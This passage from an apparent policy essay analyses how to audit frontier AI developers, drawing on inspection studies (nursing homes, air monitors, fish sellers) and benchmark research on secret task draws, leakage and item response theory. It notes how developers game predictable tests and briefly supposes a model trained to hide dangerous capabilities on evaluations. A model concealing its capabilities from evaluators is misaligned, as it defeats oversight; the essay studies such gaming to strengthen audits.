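*q* > *c* / (*c* + *F*).

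If a review costs $2 million and the penalty for concealing an event is $8 million, the chance of discovery must exceed 20% to deter concealment. If auditors can learn of the event only from the developer, that chance is zero and no penalty is large enough. Event-based checks therefore need another source of information, such as resident auditors, whistleblowers or random inspections.

### Auditors and staff who get to know each other

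People who share an office for years may become reluctant to embarrass one another. An auditor may also soften a report to keep the company's cooperation or improve their chances of being hired there.

Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about this pressure in their report on the OpenAI investigation. They say that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so a ban on fees would not have removed the problem, which arose even though the investigation lasted only six days.

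Familiarity also helps, because an auditor who knows the systems will find more lapses. In the deterrence formula, a resident auditor who detects 80% of lapses but reports only three-quarters of those deters as much as an unfamiliar auditor who detects 60% and reports them all. If the unfamiliar auditor detects only 40%, the resident deters more, despite being friendlier with the company.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating auditors, having the auditors' colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings, and imposing a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with the company or its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. But rotation means each new auditor must learn the developer's systems, and it may require more qualified people than the field has.

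A resident auditor may also change how the company's staff behave. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that auditors can't see, but also note that employees may tell a resident auditor things in casual conversation that they would never write in a formal document. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The pilots were too short to show whether employees become more open or more guarded over a year, so auditors will need to compare what people tell them with logs and other records.

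### Choosing what to look at each day

Permanent auditors still have to choose what to examine, even though they don't have to choose when to arrive. Suppose a team of six audits 60 systems, and each auditor can examine one system a week. If the team works through a fixed list, it reaches each system every ten weeks, and the people who run a system know after each examination that they have nine weeks before the next one.

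If the team instead draws six systems at random each week, every system has a 10% chance of being checked, however recently the auditors last checked it. In the earlier weekly example, where carelessness gains the developer 1 and a check detects it 80% of the time, a 10% chance deters carelessness only if the penalty exceeds 11.5. With the original penalty of 4, the team would have to check more than 15 systems a week. Permanent auditors can therefore face the same shortage of checks as visiting ones, and they have the same reasons to make checks more likely for the systems that a developer gains most by neglecting.

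Charnock and colleagues include random samples in their own list of evidence that auditors could use. For instance, they suggest that auditors test randomly chosen training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model learns) to see whether these reward bad behaviour. Sampling also exposes fewer of the company's secrets than handing over the whole collection.

Random selection can also test whether a developer has supplied complete data. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched their transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If agents missing from a dataset wrote 3% of the messages, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those messages.

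A resident team may find it easier than a visiting one to keep such choices secret. In the earlier calculations, surprise lost much of its value when a company could see that a check had taken place. Everyone notices a group of visitors, but people who see a resident auditor reading stored transcripts can't easily tell which system the transcripts come from.

The security rules could undo this advantage. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers protect commercial secrets by logging what auditors do and comparing it with the approved scope. If the managers of a system can read those logs, they can tell when an auditor is examining it. The developer could restrict the logs to a security team that isn't involved in the work under review, though auditors would still rely on the company to keep the logs within that team.

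The team also can't choose all its work at random. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and auditors' expertise matter alongside access. If auditors examine different systems with different methods every quarter, they will struggle to tell whether the company has improved. They could run one fixed set of tests each quarter for comparison and choose the rest of their work by a secret draw.

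## Do inspected organisations exploit predictable checks?

The case for secret dates depends on the assumption that organisations slacken when they know no check is due. Economists have tested this assumption in several industries, though not in AI. Inspectors usually see an organisation only during inspections, so the most useful studies have a second source of information that covers the time between checks, such as payroll records, satellites or researchers posing as customers.

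### Nursing homes between inspections

American nursing homes undergo an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A team spends around five days in the home, and its findings feed into a public rating. A home can judge how likely an inspection is from the time since the last one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) reports that 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The weekly chance of an inspection is close to zero until about week 35 and then climbs steeply.

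Homes must also report each care worker's daily hours. Gandhi and colleagues combined these payroll records with data on care, such as how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs, into a single index of effort. Effort jumps during an inspection. It stays somewhat raised for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check whether the home has fixed its faults, and then settles at its lowest level. It rises again as the next inspection becomes likely.

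Patients are also more likely to die in the middle of the cycle, when effort is low. A rise in effort of one standard deviation of a home's normal week-to-week variation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the pattern could arise from sicker patients arriving mid-cycle rather than from homes slackening. They predicted each patient's survival from facts recorded before admission, such as age and diagnosis, and found no detectable change in these predictions over the cycle. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also raise their effort sooner, as they would if they were anticipating inspections. For-profit homes respond more strongly than non-profit ones.

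An inspection can therefore be unannounced and still predictable enough to exploit. Gandhi and colleagues found that the time since the last inspection also helps to predict the next one for mines, public housing, drug factories and New York restaurants. A rule that requires a check at least once in a given period makes checks predictable almost automatically, because an organisation that has gone most of the period without one knows that it must be due soon.

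*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) finds that nursing homes respond to an inspection by adding staff, improving care, admitting fewer patients and temporarily discharging more of them. Nearly all of these changes vanish as soon as the inspection is over, but the resulting ratings still predict which homes are better. A check that organisations can prepare for may therefore rank them fairly well while making all of them look better than they are. Such a check would be more useful to a customer choosing between two AI developers than to a regulator deciding whether either is safe enough.

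### Why a steady risk gets more effort from the same inspections

The nursing-home data also bear on whether an auditor should spread its checks evenly or concentrate them, which depends on how effort responds to the chance of an inspection. Gandhi and colleagues found that effort rises quickly as that chance first increases from zero, then more slowly (a concave response). One likely reason is that the first improvements are the easiest.

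Suppose a home's effort equals the square root of the weekly chance of an inspection, measured in percent. If the chance is zero in half of all weeks and 4% in the other half, average effort is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If the chance is 2% every week, effort is √2, or about 1.41. Inspectors make the same number of visits in both cases, but the steady risk produces 41% more effort.

If effort rose in proportion to the risk of inspection, the two schedules would do equally well. Concentrating the checks would be better if a home made no effort until the risk passed some threshold above 2%. The developer in the earlier weekly examples behaves like this, which is why an auditor with too few checks did better by announcing which weeks it might check. Nursing homes seem to respond even to small risks, which favours spreading the checks out.

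Gandhi and colleagues had no data on American nursing homes facing the same risk of inspection every week, so they simulated it. In their model, a home chooses its effort each week by weighing the cost against the chance of being rewarded for it at an inspection. They fitted the model to the observed cycle of effort and past inspection results, then changed the timing rule while keeping the average at about one inspection every 53 weeks. The last column of the table shows how much the regulator has learned about a home's quality, from 0% (nothing) to 100% (its exact quality).

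| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's average information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current practice | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |

Unpredictable timing saves 92 more lives a year than current practice, a gain of about 10%. The regulator could get the same gain from 10% more inspections with today's timing. Unpredictable timing also leaves the regulator with 2.7% less information in an average week, because some homes go a long time without an inspection. A regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer current practice.

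In inspection theory, fixed dates suit an auditor who mainly wants to learn, but here they add almost nothing to what the regulator knows. One reason is that nearly half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, so what the regulator knows about them stays current.

The cycles in effort and survival are observed, but all the figures in the table are simulated, including the 886 lives that current inspections save. A constant chance of inspection would be about 1.9% a week, which is well within the range that homes already face. But a home at 1.9% today knows that its chance of inspection is about to rise and may already be hiring for it, so it might do more than a home whose chance would stay at 1.9%. The model includes an estimate of how much it costs to change staffing quickly to allow for this, but only a trial of random timing could confirm the result.

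The estimates also suggest that a home's past effort matters little when inspectors arrive. The model measures readiness as a running average, with a weight of about 75% on the current week and the rest on all earlier weeks combined. A home therefore gains a good deal by delaying effort until just before an inspection. This agrees with Ball and Knoepfle's theory, in which surprise matters most when evidence of neglect disappears quickly.

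### Air monitors with a published calendar

Unlike nursing homes, which have to guess when inspections will happen, American cities can look up when many of their air pollution monitors will run. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and it publishes each year's calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

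A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn, so weekly habits can't explain the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found no gap around sites that measure every day, or around monitors for pollutants that have no legal limit. When a six-day site shut down, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without moving them to other days.

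The gap was more than 7%, much larger than the average, after a month in which a county's particle level exceeded the annual legal standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. There was no gap when pollution was far below the standard. A county that violates the standard faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads, so officials and companies have good reason to care about a reading near the limit.

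A gap of this size could hide a county's breach of the standard. Suppose a monitor records an average of exactly 15, which complies, on the days it runs, and the air is 7% worse on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The true average is then (15 + 5 × 16.05)/6, or about 15.9, which exceeds the standard.

Local governments may have helped produce the clean days. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. This influenced only around 100 of more than 6,000 warnings, so it explains at most a small part of the gap. Still, a body with a duty to protect the public can also have an interest in a good test result.

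The EPA chose a regular cycle partly because random dates would have been harder to administer. More frequent monitoring might also have reduced the problem. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Measuring every day removes any reason to time emissions, but the EPA's 1993 figures put its cost at about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day.

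Secret dates would not have prevented every kind of gaming. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that local operators had switched off strategically. They tested more than 1,300 and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Operators who can switch off a monitor can game it without knowing the schedule in advance, and a developer that can delay an auditor's access could game an audit in the same way.

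### Restaurants that see the inspector next door

A much shorter warning may be enough if the faults are easy to fix. Inspectors in Los Angeles County visit restaurants and food shops one to three times a year without notice. In a hotel or food court, they often inspect several kitchens on the same day, so staff in the later kitchens may hear that an inspector is in the building.

Makofske used this to compare each kitchen's results on days when it had the only inspection at its location with its results on days when it had one of several. The sample covered 9,545 inspections of 1,913 establishments. When a kitchen had the only inspection, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. Because the most serious violations are rare, the 16.3% increase amounts to one more for every 36 inspections. The full effect of surprise is probably greater, because the first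 kitchen inspected in each group also gets no warning.

Inspectors didn't choose the days at random, however. An inspector with four kitchens to visit may also look less carefully at each one, which would produce the same pattern even if no kitchen tidied up. Makofske's comparison accounts for differences between kitchens and between dates, but not for less careful inspections.

### Fish sellers who learned the timetable

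The best evidence on timing comes from an experiment in Chile, because a lottery decided who got predictable checks. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while the fish breed. In 2015, the national fisheries service let researchers design its inspections of street markets. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results.

Fish sellers in Chile travel in groups, called circuits, between neighbourhood markets. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. In 39 of the inspected circuits, officials followed a regular timetable, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine. In the other 44, the researchers randomised the days without changing the number of visits per week. A seller who was caught lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

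To find out whether stalls sold hake when no inspector was there, the researchers sent people who looked like ordinary shoppers to ask for it, making about 900 visits in the month. Predictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 6.0 percentage points compared with uninspected circuits, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19.2 points. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. The size of the effect of unpredictable inspections is much less certain, as the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 1 to 38 points.

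Sellers adapted by selling more hake in the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors had not visited, though this evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose those markets itself. Some also kept the fish in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors rarely fined them for it.

In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of sellers offered this "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. In uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected one, no sellers did either. These practices spread during the month, and by the end of September nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in the inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen.

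The timetable seems to have made hiding easier. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule. In circuits with predictable visits, the share of "frozen" hake also rose from 7.2% in the first half of September to 10% in the second, although keeping August fish frozen should have become harder as the month went on.

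These tricks would have misled an agency that counted only the hake on display. In circuits with inspections but no publicity campaign, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points compared with circuits that had neither. The share selling hake in any form fell by 13.0 percentage points, a drop that could have been due to chance.

Contrary to the simple deterrence formula, two visits a week reduced hake sales by only 7.0 points, while one visit a week reduced them by 16.2. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that sellers who were visited more often learned the weaknesses of the inspections sooner. That is plausible, but the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. The experiment also lasted only a month, and in their own model more frequent visits are more effective in the long run.

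An inspected organisation could exploit an AI auditor that always reads the same logs and accepts the same excuses, even if the audits happen on random dates.

### When inspectors choose better than a lottery

The main evidence against random checks is an experiment on 960 heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator normally chose which factories to inspect. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, 481 of the factories received extra inspections that the regulator could not direct. Each of the 481 was certain to get one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, an average of about three a year.

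The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but the factories complied only slightly more. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) think this was because random visits missed the worst offenders. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. In the first version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average random inspection cost a factory only half as much as an ordinary one.

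The experiment changed which factories the inspectors visited and how often. It didn't compare secret dates with known ones, so it doesn't contradict the results from Chile. An auditor can choose its target on suspicion and still arrive on a random date. The Indian result suggests that giving every target equal odds of inspection can work badly, as it did in the airport examples. An auditor with useful information about where the problems are should use it to weight the draw.

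Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's inspectors had poor information about each factory's pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Without the random inspections, it would have been impossible to judge the inspectors' choices, because an auditor that examines only what it suspects never learns how many problems it has missed elsewhere.

There are too few frontier AI developers for the choice of company to matter much, but auditors still have to choose which of a company's systems to check. In the earlier example, six resident auditors drew at random from 60 systems each week, and a penalty above 11.5 deterred carelessness. If four of them instead examine the four most suspicious systems and two draw from the remaining 56, each of those 56 has a 3.6% chance of being checked each week, down from 10%, and the penalty must exceed 34. Targeting is worth the weaker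 deterrence if the auditors' suspicions are accurate, or if neglect of the suspicious systems would do much more harm than neglect of the others.

### What AI developers have done

AI developers adapt to tests they know. The best-documented case involves a public leaderboard rather than a safety check. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models, and companies use the ranking in their advertising. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the results they liked. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

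Picking the best of 27 scores raises the published result even if all 27 versions are equally good. If chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above the true level on average. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it quoted an Arena score for an experimental version tuned for conversation, not for the model it released to the public.

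Singh and colleagues also estimated that training on data from the site could improve a model's performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the episode is still good evidence that developers will tailor a model to a known test, and choose which version to enter, when a high score is worth money.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer changing its safety conduct around the known date of a check, for example by adding people to review alarms before an audit and removing them afterwards.

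The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such behaviour is rare. The studies of nursing homes, air pollution and fish sellers all relied on measurements made outside the inspections. The comparable records for AI developers would be monitoring logs, staff assignments and alarm response times, which the companies keep private. Regular outside audits are also so new that developers have had few audit dates around which to change their behaviour.

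### How far the other industries are a guide

A developer's work most resembles nursing-home staffing where the developer can speed it up or slow it down within days. For example, managers can move people on and off alarm review as easily as a nursing home can add shifts. The nursing-home results provide little evidence about capability tests, for which an announced date already seemed sensible.

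Zou's results suggest looking for gaming where the outcome of a check is in doubt. A developer whose model is far below a danger threshold has little to gain from preparing for a check, but a developer has much more to gain if it is about to release an important product and expects an auditor's report to decide whether it can.

Whether developers game audits also depends on the consequences of a bad result. Under the Illinois law, the main consequence of a poor audit report for a company may be embarrassment. A developer that faces only minor consequences has little reason to stage a good performance for the auditors or to behave well between audits, so an absence of gaming would not necessarily show that it was behaving well.

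The sizes of these effects don't transfer to frontier AI. The 1.6% difference in pollution and the 7.75% difference in kitchen violations are averages over many organisations, some of which may not have changed their behaviour at all. The main worry with frontier AI is a single disaster. A developer could be careful for 50 weeks of the year and cause one in the other two, and those two weeks would barely change its average for the year.

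The motives of AI developers are also hard to compare with those of nursing homes and fish sellers. For-profit nursing homes followed the inspection cycle more closely than non-profit ones, and frontier developers compete hard for customers and investors. But a fish seller bears almost none of the harm from one more illegal sale, whereas an accident with its own model could ruin an AI company. Some of the company's employees may also care more about preventing an accident than about passing an audit.

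Auditors could soon measure some of this instead of guessing. Once the compulsory audits in Illinois begin, an auditor with a full year of logs could plot how quickly staff responded to alarms in the weeks before and after each audit. If response times fell as the audit approached and rose again afterwards, the developer would be following the same cycle as the nursing homes.

Such a study would have very few cases. The nursing-home estimates imply about 15,500 inspections a year, while five developers with one audit each would provide five. With so few, a 5% difference in response times could easily be due to chance. But if staff at one company answered alarms within four hours in the month of the audit and took three days in every other month, the logs alone would be reason to ask whether the company was exploiting the audit's predictable timing.

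## Can test content be random and scores still comparable?

To keep developers from training on the questions, an auditor needs a private benchmark, a set of test tasks that developers can't see in advance. The auditor may also want to draw different tasks each time, but that makes scores harder to compare. If one model gets 72% of its questions right and another gets 68% of a different set, the second set may have been harder.

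Even without seeing a test's questions, a developer could train only for the kinds of task it includes. Secrecy can also discourage this.

### Why one secret task can do more than a published list

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study this selective training as a game between an auditor and a developer. A task is anything that gives a model a score, from a single prompt to a large set of questions, and a higher score is always better. Each task has a weight that reflects how much it matters to society. The auditor wants the model to have the highest weighted average score over all tasks that matter, but it knows only some of them. The developer may know some that the auditor doesn't.

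The auditor first announces how it will score models and choose tasks. The developer then decides how to train its model. Finally, the auditor chooses the tasks and publishes the score, which is all the developer cares about.

If the auditor announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer builds the model that does best on that list. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed list that omits any task can't guarantee the best model for society. Any model that isn't the best on the list might excel at a missing task. If that task matters enough, society would prefer this model, but the developer has no reason to build it. A fixed list may still work well in practice if the missing tasks are unimportant or need the same skills as the listed ones.

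Suppose the auditor draws one task at random from those it holds, and the developer must finish training before it learns which. The developer also doesn't know which tasks the auditor holds. The developer's best plan is to maximise its average score over every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

Suppose four tasks matter equally, and a model's score on each is the square root of the share of training effort the developer spends on it. The auditor can test only two of them. If it announces which two, the developer spends half its effort on each and scores about 0.71 on both, but 0 on the other two, for an average of 0.35. If the auditor instead secretly picks one of those two to test, and the developer thinks all four are equally likely to be picked, the developer spends a quarter of its effort on each task, including the two the auditor can't test,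 and scores 0.5 on all four.

This works only because the developer overestimates the auditor. In the airport security games, the defender could safely publish its odds because it knew every target. An auditor with blind spots can announce that it will draw at random, but it shouldn't reveal the pool it draws from.

The developer's beliefs don't have to be exactly right. Truong and colleagues measure the error by the total variation distance, TV, between the weights that matter to society and the probabilities the developer has in mind. To calculate it, take the difference for each task, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. If *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task, the loss to society compared with the best possible model is at most

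4*B* × TV.

Suppose the developer in the example thinks the four tasks have probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The distance is then 0.1, and with *B* equal to 1 the bound allows a loss of 0.4. The actual loss is far smaller, because the developer puts about 35% of its effort into each of the first two tasks and 15% into each of the others, which lowers the average score only from 0.5 to 0.49. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound is no use to an auditor once the distance passes 1/4. The bound shows that small errors in the developer's beliefs do limited harm, but it is a poor estimate of that harm.

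### Longer tests are more precise but give more away

A score based on one task is mostly luck. If the auditor averages over *k* tasks drawn from the *N* it holds, and a model's scores on those tasks have variance *σ*², the variance of the average is

(*σ*²/*k*) × (*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1).

When *k* is much smaller than *N*, this is roughly *σ*²/*k*, so four times as many tasks halve the typical error.

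But every task the auditor uses also shows the developer something about what the auditor tests. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with the right beliefs and then updates them as it sees more tasks. If *F* tasks exist in all, the developer has seen *kt* of them after *t* rounds, counting repeats, and what it has seen makes up a share

*kt*/(*kt* + *F*)

of its new beliefs. The table uses *F* = 400 and *t* = 50, and supposes that the auditor holds all 400 tasks and that a model's scores vary across them with a standard deviation of 20 points.

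| Tasks per round | Typical error of one score | Share of beliefs based on past tests after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 11% |
| 4 | 10 points | 33% |
| 16 | 4.9 points | 67% |
| 64 | 2.3 points | 89% |

With four tasks per round, a third of the developer's beliefs come from past tests, and an auditor can confidently rank two models only if their scores differ by well over 10 points. With 16 tasks, the scores are twice as precise, but two-thirds of the developer's beliefs come from past tests.

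How much leakage matters depends on how often the auditor tests. A public leaderboard that updates weekly would reach 50 rounds in a year. An auditor who tests once a year with 16 tasks would have given the developer only 80 tasks after five years, and the share would be 17%. For audits as rare as those planned in Illinois, leakage is a much weaker reason to keep tests short.

The share is also only an upper limit on the distance between the developer's beliefs and what matters. Learning exactly what the auditor tests would do no harm if the auditor tested everything in the right proportions, because the harm comes from learning what the auditor leaves out.

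### Fresh questions are not enough

If an auditor writes new questions every month but never asks about some areas, the developer can't memorise the answers but can still learn which areas are safe to neglect. Truong and colleagues therefore distinguish tests in which only the questions change from tests in which the areas covered also change.

In their model, the auditor finds one gap in the test's coverage each round, perhaps from incident reports or users' complaints, and is more likely to notice larger gaps. It then moves a fraction *ρ*, the correction rate, of the test's weight to tasks around that gap, which makes the developer's old observations go out of date. If *ρ* is 0.1, the share of beliefs based on past tests after 50 rounds falls from 33% to 9% for four tasks per round, and from 67% to 28% for sixteen. The test also moves closer to what matters, though random errors in finding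 and filling gaps prevent a perfect match.

A faster correction rate therefore allows longer tests. Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to the limit on leakage and find the value of *k* that makes the total smallest:

*k** = *σρF*/(√(*ρF*) − *σ*).

This applies when *ρF* is greater than *σ*². Otherwise, the auditor should use as many tasks as possible. With *F* = 400 and *σ* = √2, the formula gives 9.66 tasks when *ρ* is 0.01 and 11.52 when it is 0.1. In their simulations, the best numbers were 3 and 34, so the formula's first result was about three times too high and its second was about a third of the best number. They still consider the formula serviceable, partly because many values of *k* did almost equally well at the faster rate.

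The formula also gives equal weight to a unit of variance and a unit of lost performance. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so *σ* = √2 is unrealistically high for most tests. With *σ* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.3 tasks per round, which would leave a typical error of about 18 points. A regulator enforcing a pass mark would have to give precision much more weight.

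Truong and colleagues based their simulations on 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills and used it to build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated auditor knew about only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

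When the auditor published its tasks, the developer concentrated on the four skills they covered, regardless of how many tasks there were. A developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society when the auditor instead drew one task in secret. Over 200 rounds, the loss from leakage kept growing if the auditor never corrected its coverage, and grew faster with longer tests. With correction rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was a long test that the auditor rarely changed, which Truong and colleagues say describes many existing benchmarks.

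These simulations did not involve developers training real models, so they show what follows from the assumptions rather than how companies behave. Fast correction may also be hard. HELM, a large public set of language model tests from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year.

### What the theory leaves out

The game is about getting developers to improve a broad range of abilities. That goal fits some safety tests, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests in many languages or whether its safeguards resist many kinds of attack. It doesn't fit tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may want a low score. A secret draw would still force such a developer to prepare for many possible questions, but the developer could do this by removing the dangerous knowledge or by training the model to hide it, and the theory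 gives no reason to expect removal.

The results also depend on what the developer believes, which an auditor can't easily observe. A developer that correctly believes nobody can test for persuasion gains nothing by working on it, even if the test content is drawn in secret. Developers may also learn from audit law what won't be tested, as in Illinois, where each developer's own published framework largely sets the scope of the audit.

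Hidden scoring can also reward the wrong things. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. They compared public benchmarks with private ones that hid both the questions and the weight of each skill. Making benchmarks private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few, depending on which skills gained weight in the hidden version. They present this as a hypothesis to test, since language models or simple rules made the simulated companies' decisions.

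### Comparing scores from different questions

School examiners have the same problem, because they write new questions every year but want to compare students across years. One solution is to repeat some questions, called anchor items, from one year's exam to the next.

Suppose the models that scored 72% and 68% also answered the same 30 anchor items, and got 60% and 66% of them right, respectively. The second model did 6 points better on these shared items, so it would probably have scored about 78% on the first model's other questions. It scored 68% on its own questions, so those were about 10 points harder. This assumes that the anchor items resemble the rest of the test, so that a 6-point lead on them means a lead of about 6 points elsewhere.

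Anchor items are also the questions that developers are most likely to have seen, because auditors reuse them. If the second developer had trained on the thirty anchor items and raised its anchor score from 66% to 76%, the same calculation would have inflated its model's result for the whole test to 88%.

With AI models, an auditor can avoid anchor items by giving both tests to the same models. It could keep a few open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers and run every new test on them first. If they average 50% on one test and 44% on the next, the second is about 6 points harder for them. The auditor can learn this without showing any developer the questions, and the reference models don't improve from year to year as students do.

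Percentages are awkward for this purpose, because a difference of 6 points doesn't mean the same thing near 50% as it does near 100%. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many large exams, instead estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker on one scale. In a common version, a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

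Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance that a weak model gets it right, for example by guessing. If *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, a model with an ability of 1 will get about 73% on a test whose questions all have difficulty 0, and 50% if they all have difficulty 1. Both scores give the same estimate of ability, so the auditor can compare models that answered entirely different questions.

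Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, applied this method to more than 3,000 language models and five public benchmarks. They split each benchmark into random halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the two rankings correlated at 0.943 when based on percentage scores and 0.981 when based on estimated abilities. Random halves therefore gave similar rankings even with percentage scores alone. But these models ranged from nearly random guessers to highly capable systems, and a random draw could still easily change the order of a few frontier models with almost the same ability.

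Difficulty estimates also go out of date. Li and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in ARC, a science test, using only models released before May 2024, and then tested newer models. At their strictest setting, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. An auditor's reference models will always be somewhat behind the frontier. If none of them can answer a question, the auditor can't tell whether it is hard or nearly impossible.

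Item response theory, in this form, also assumes that every question measures the same underlying ability. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a project that generates new strategy games for testing language models, shows how this assumption can fail for an individual model. Ten models played six games, and their rankings in each game were similar to those on the project's main leaderboard, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.88. But Claude Fable 5.1, fifth on the leaderboard, came first in a board game and between sixth and eighth in three card games. If an auditor had drawn a single game at random, Claude's rank would have depended heavily on which game it was.

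An auditor can reduce this problem by fixing the number of questions from each area and picking the questions within each area at random. Every model is then tested on the same mix of areas, weighted by what a developer would gain from neglecting each one. The auditor can also publish a separate score for each area, so that a model with uneven abilities doesn't look average in all of them.

### Shorter tests and overused questions

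ATLAS, a system built by Li and colleagues, chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. An auditor learns most from a question when the model has about an even chance of getting it right. In the simple case without guessing, the information from a question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 when the model is 95% likely to succeed, so the first question gives about five times as much information as the second.

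ATLAS starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 questions, it used an average of 41 questions to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157. A simple random draw of 100 questions gave an error of 0.240. The advantage was smaller on WinoGrande, where ATLAS had an error of 0.155 with 70 questions and a random draw of 100 had an error of 0.167.

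ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative, because always picking the most informative one would give models of similar ability nearly the same test. No question appeared in more than 12% of the tests, and two models' tests shared 11% to 23% of their questions, depending on the benchmark. If ATLAS had drawn 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions purely at random, two tests would have shared less than 1% of their questions on average. Favoring informative questions makes each test shorter, but the best questions are reused more often and become less useful sooner.

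Tests of frontier models would probably share even more questions than these averages suggest, because few questions are hard enough for these models. An auditor can reduce the overlap by setting a stricter limit on how often it uses each question, known in testing as exposure control, but the test will be somewhat longer.

AI testing needs tighter limits on reusing questions than school exams. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that students remember only part of a test, whereas an auditor who queries a model over an API sends the developer every question in full. The developer could log the questions and use them in training. The safest rule is never to give the same developer a question twice. With 2,000 questions and 100 per check, an auditor could check each developer 20 times before running out.

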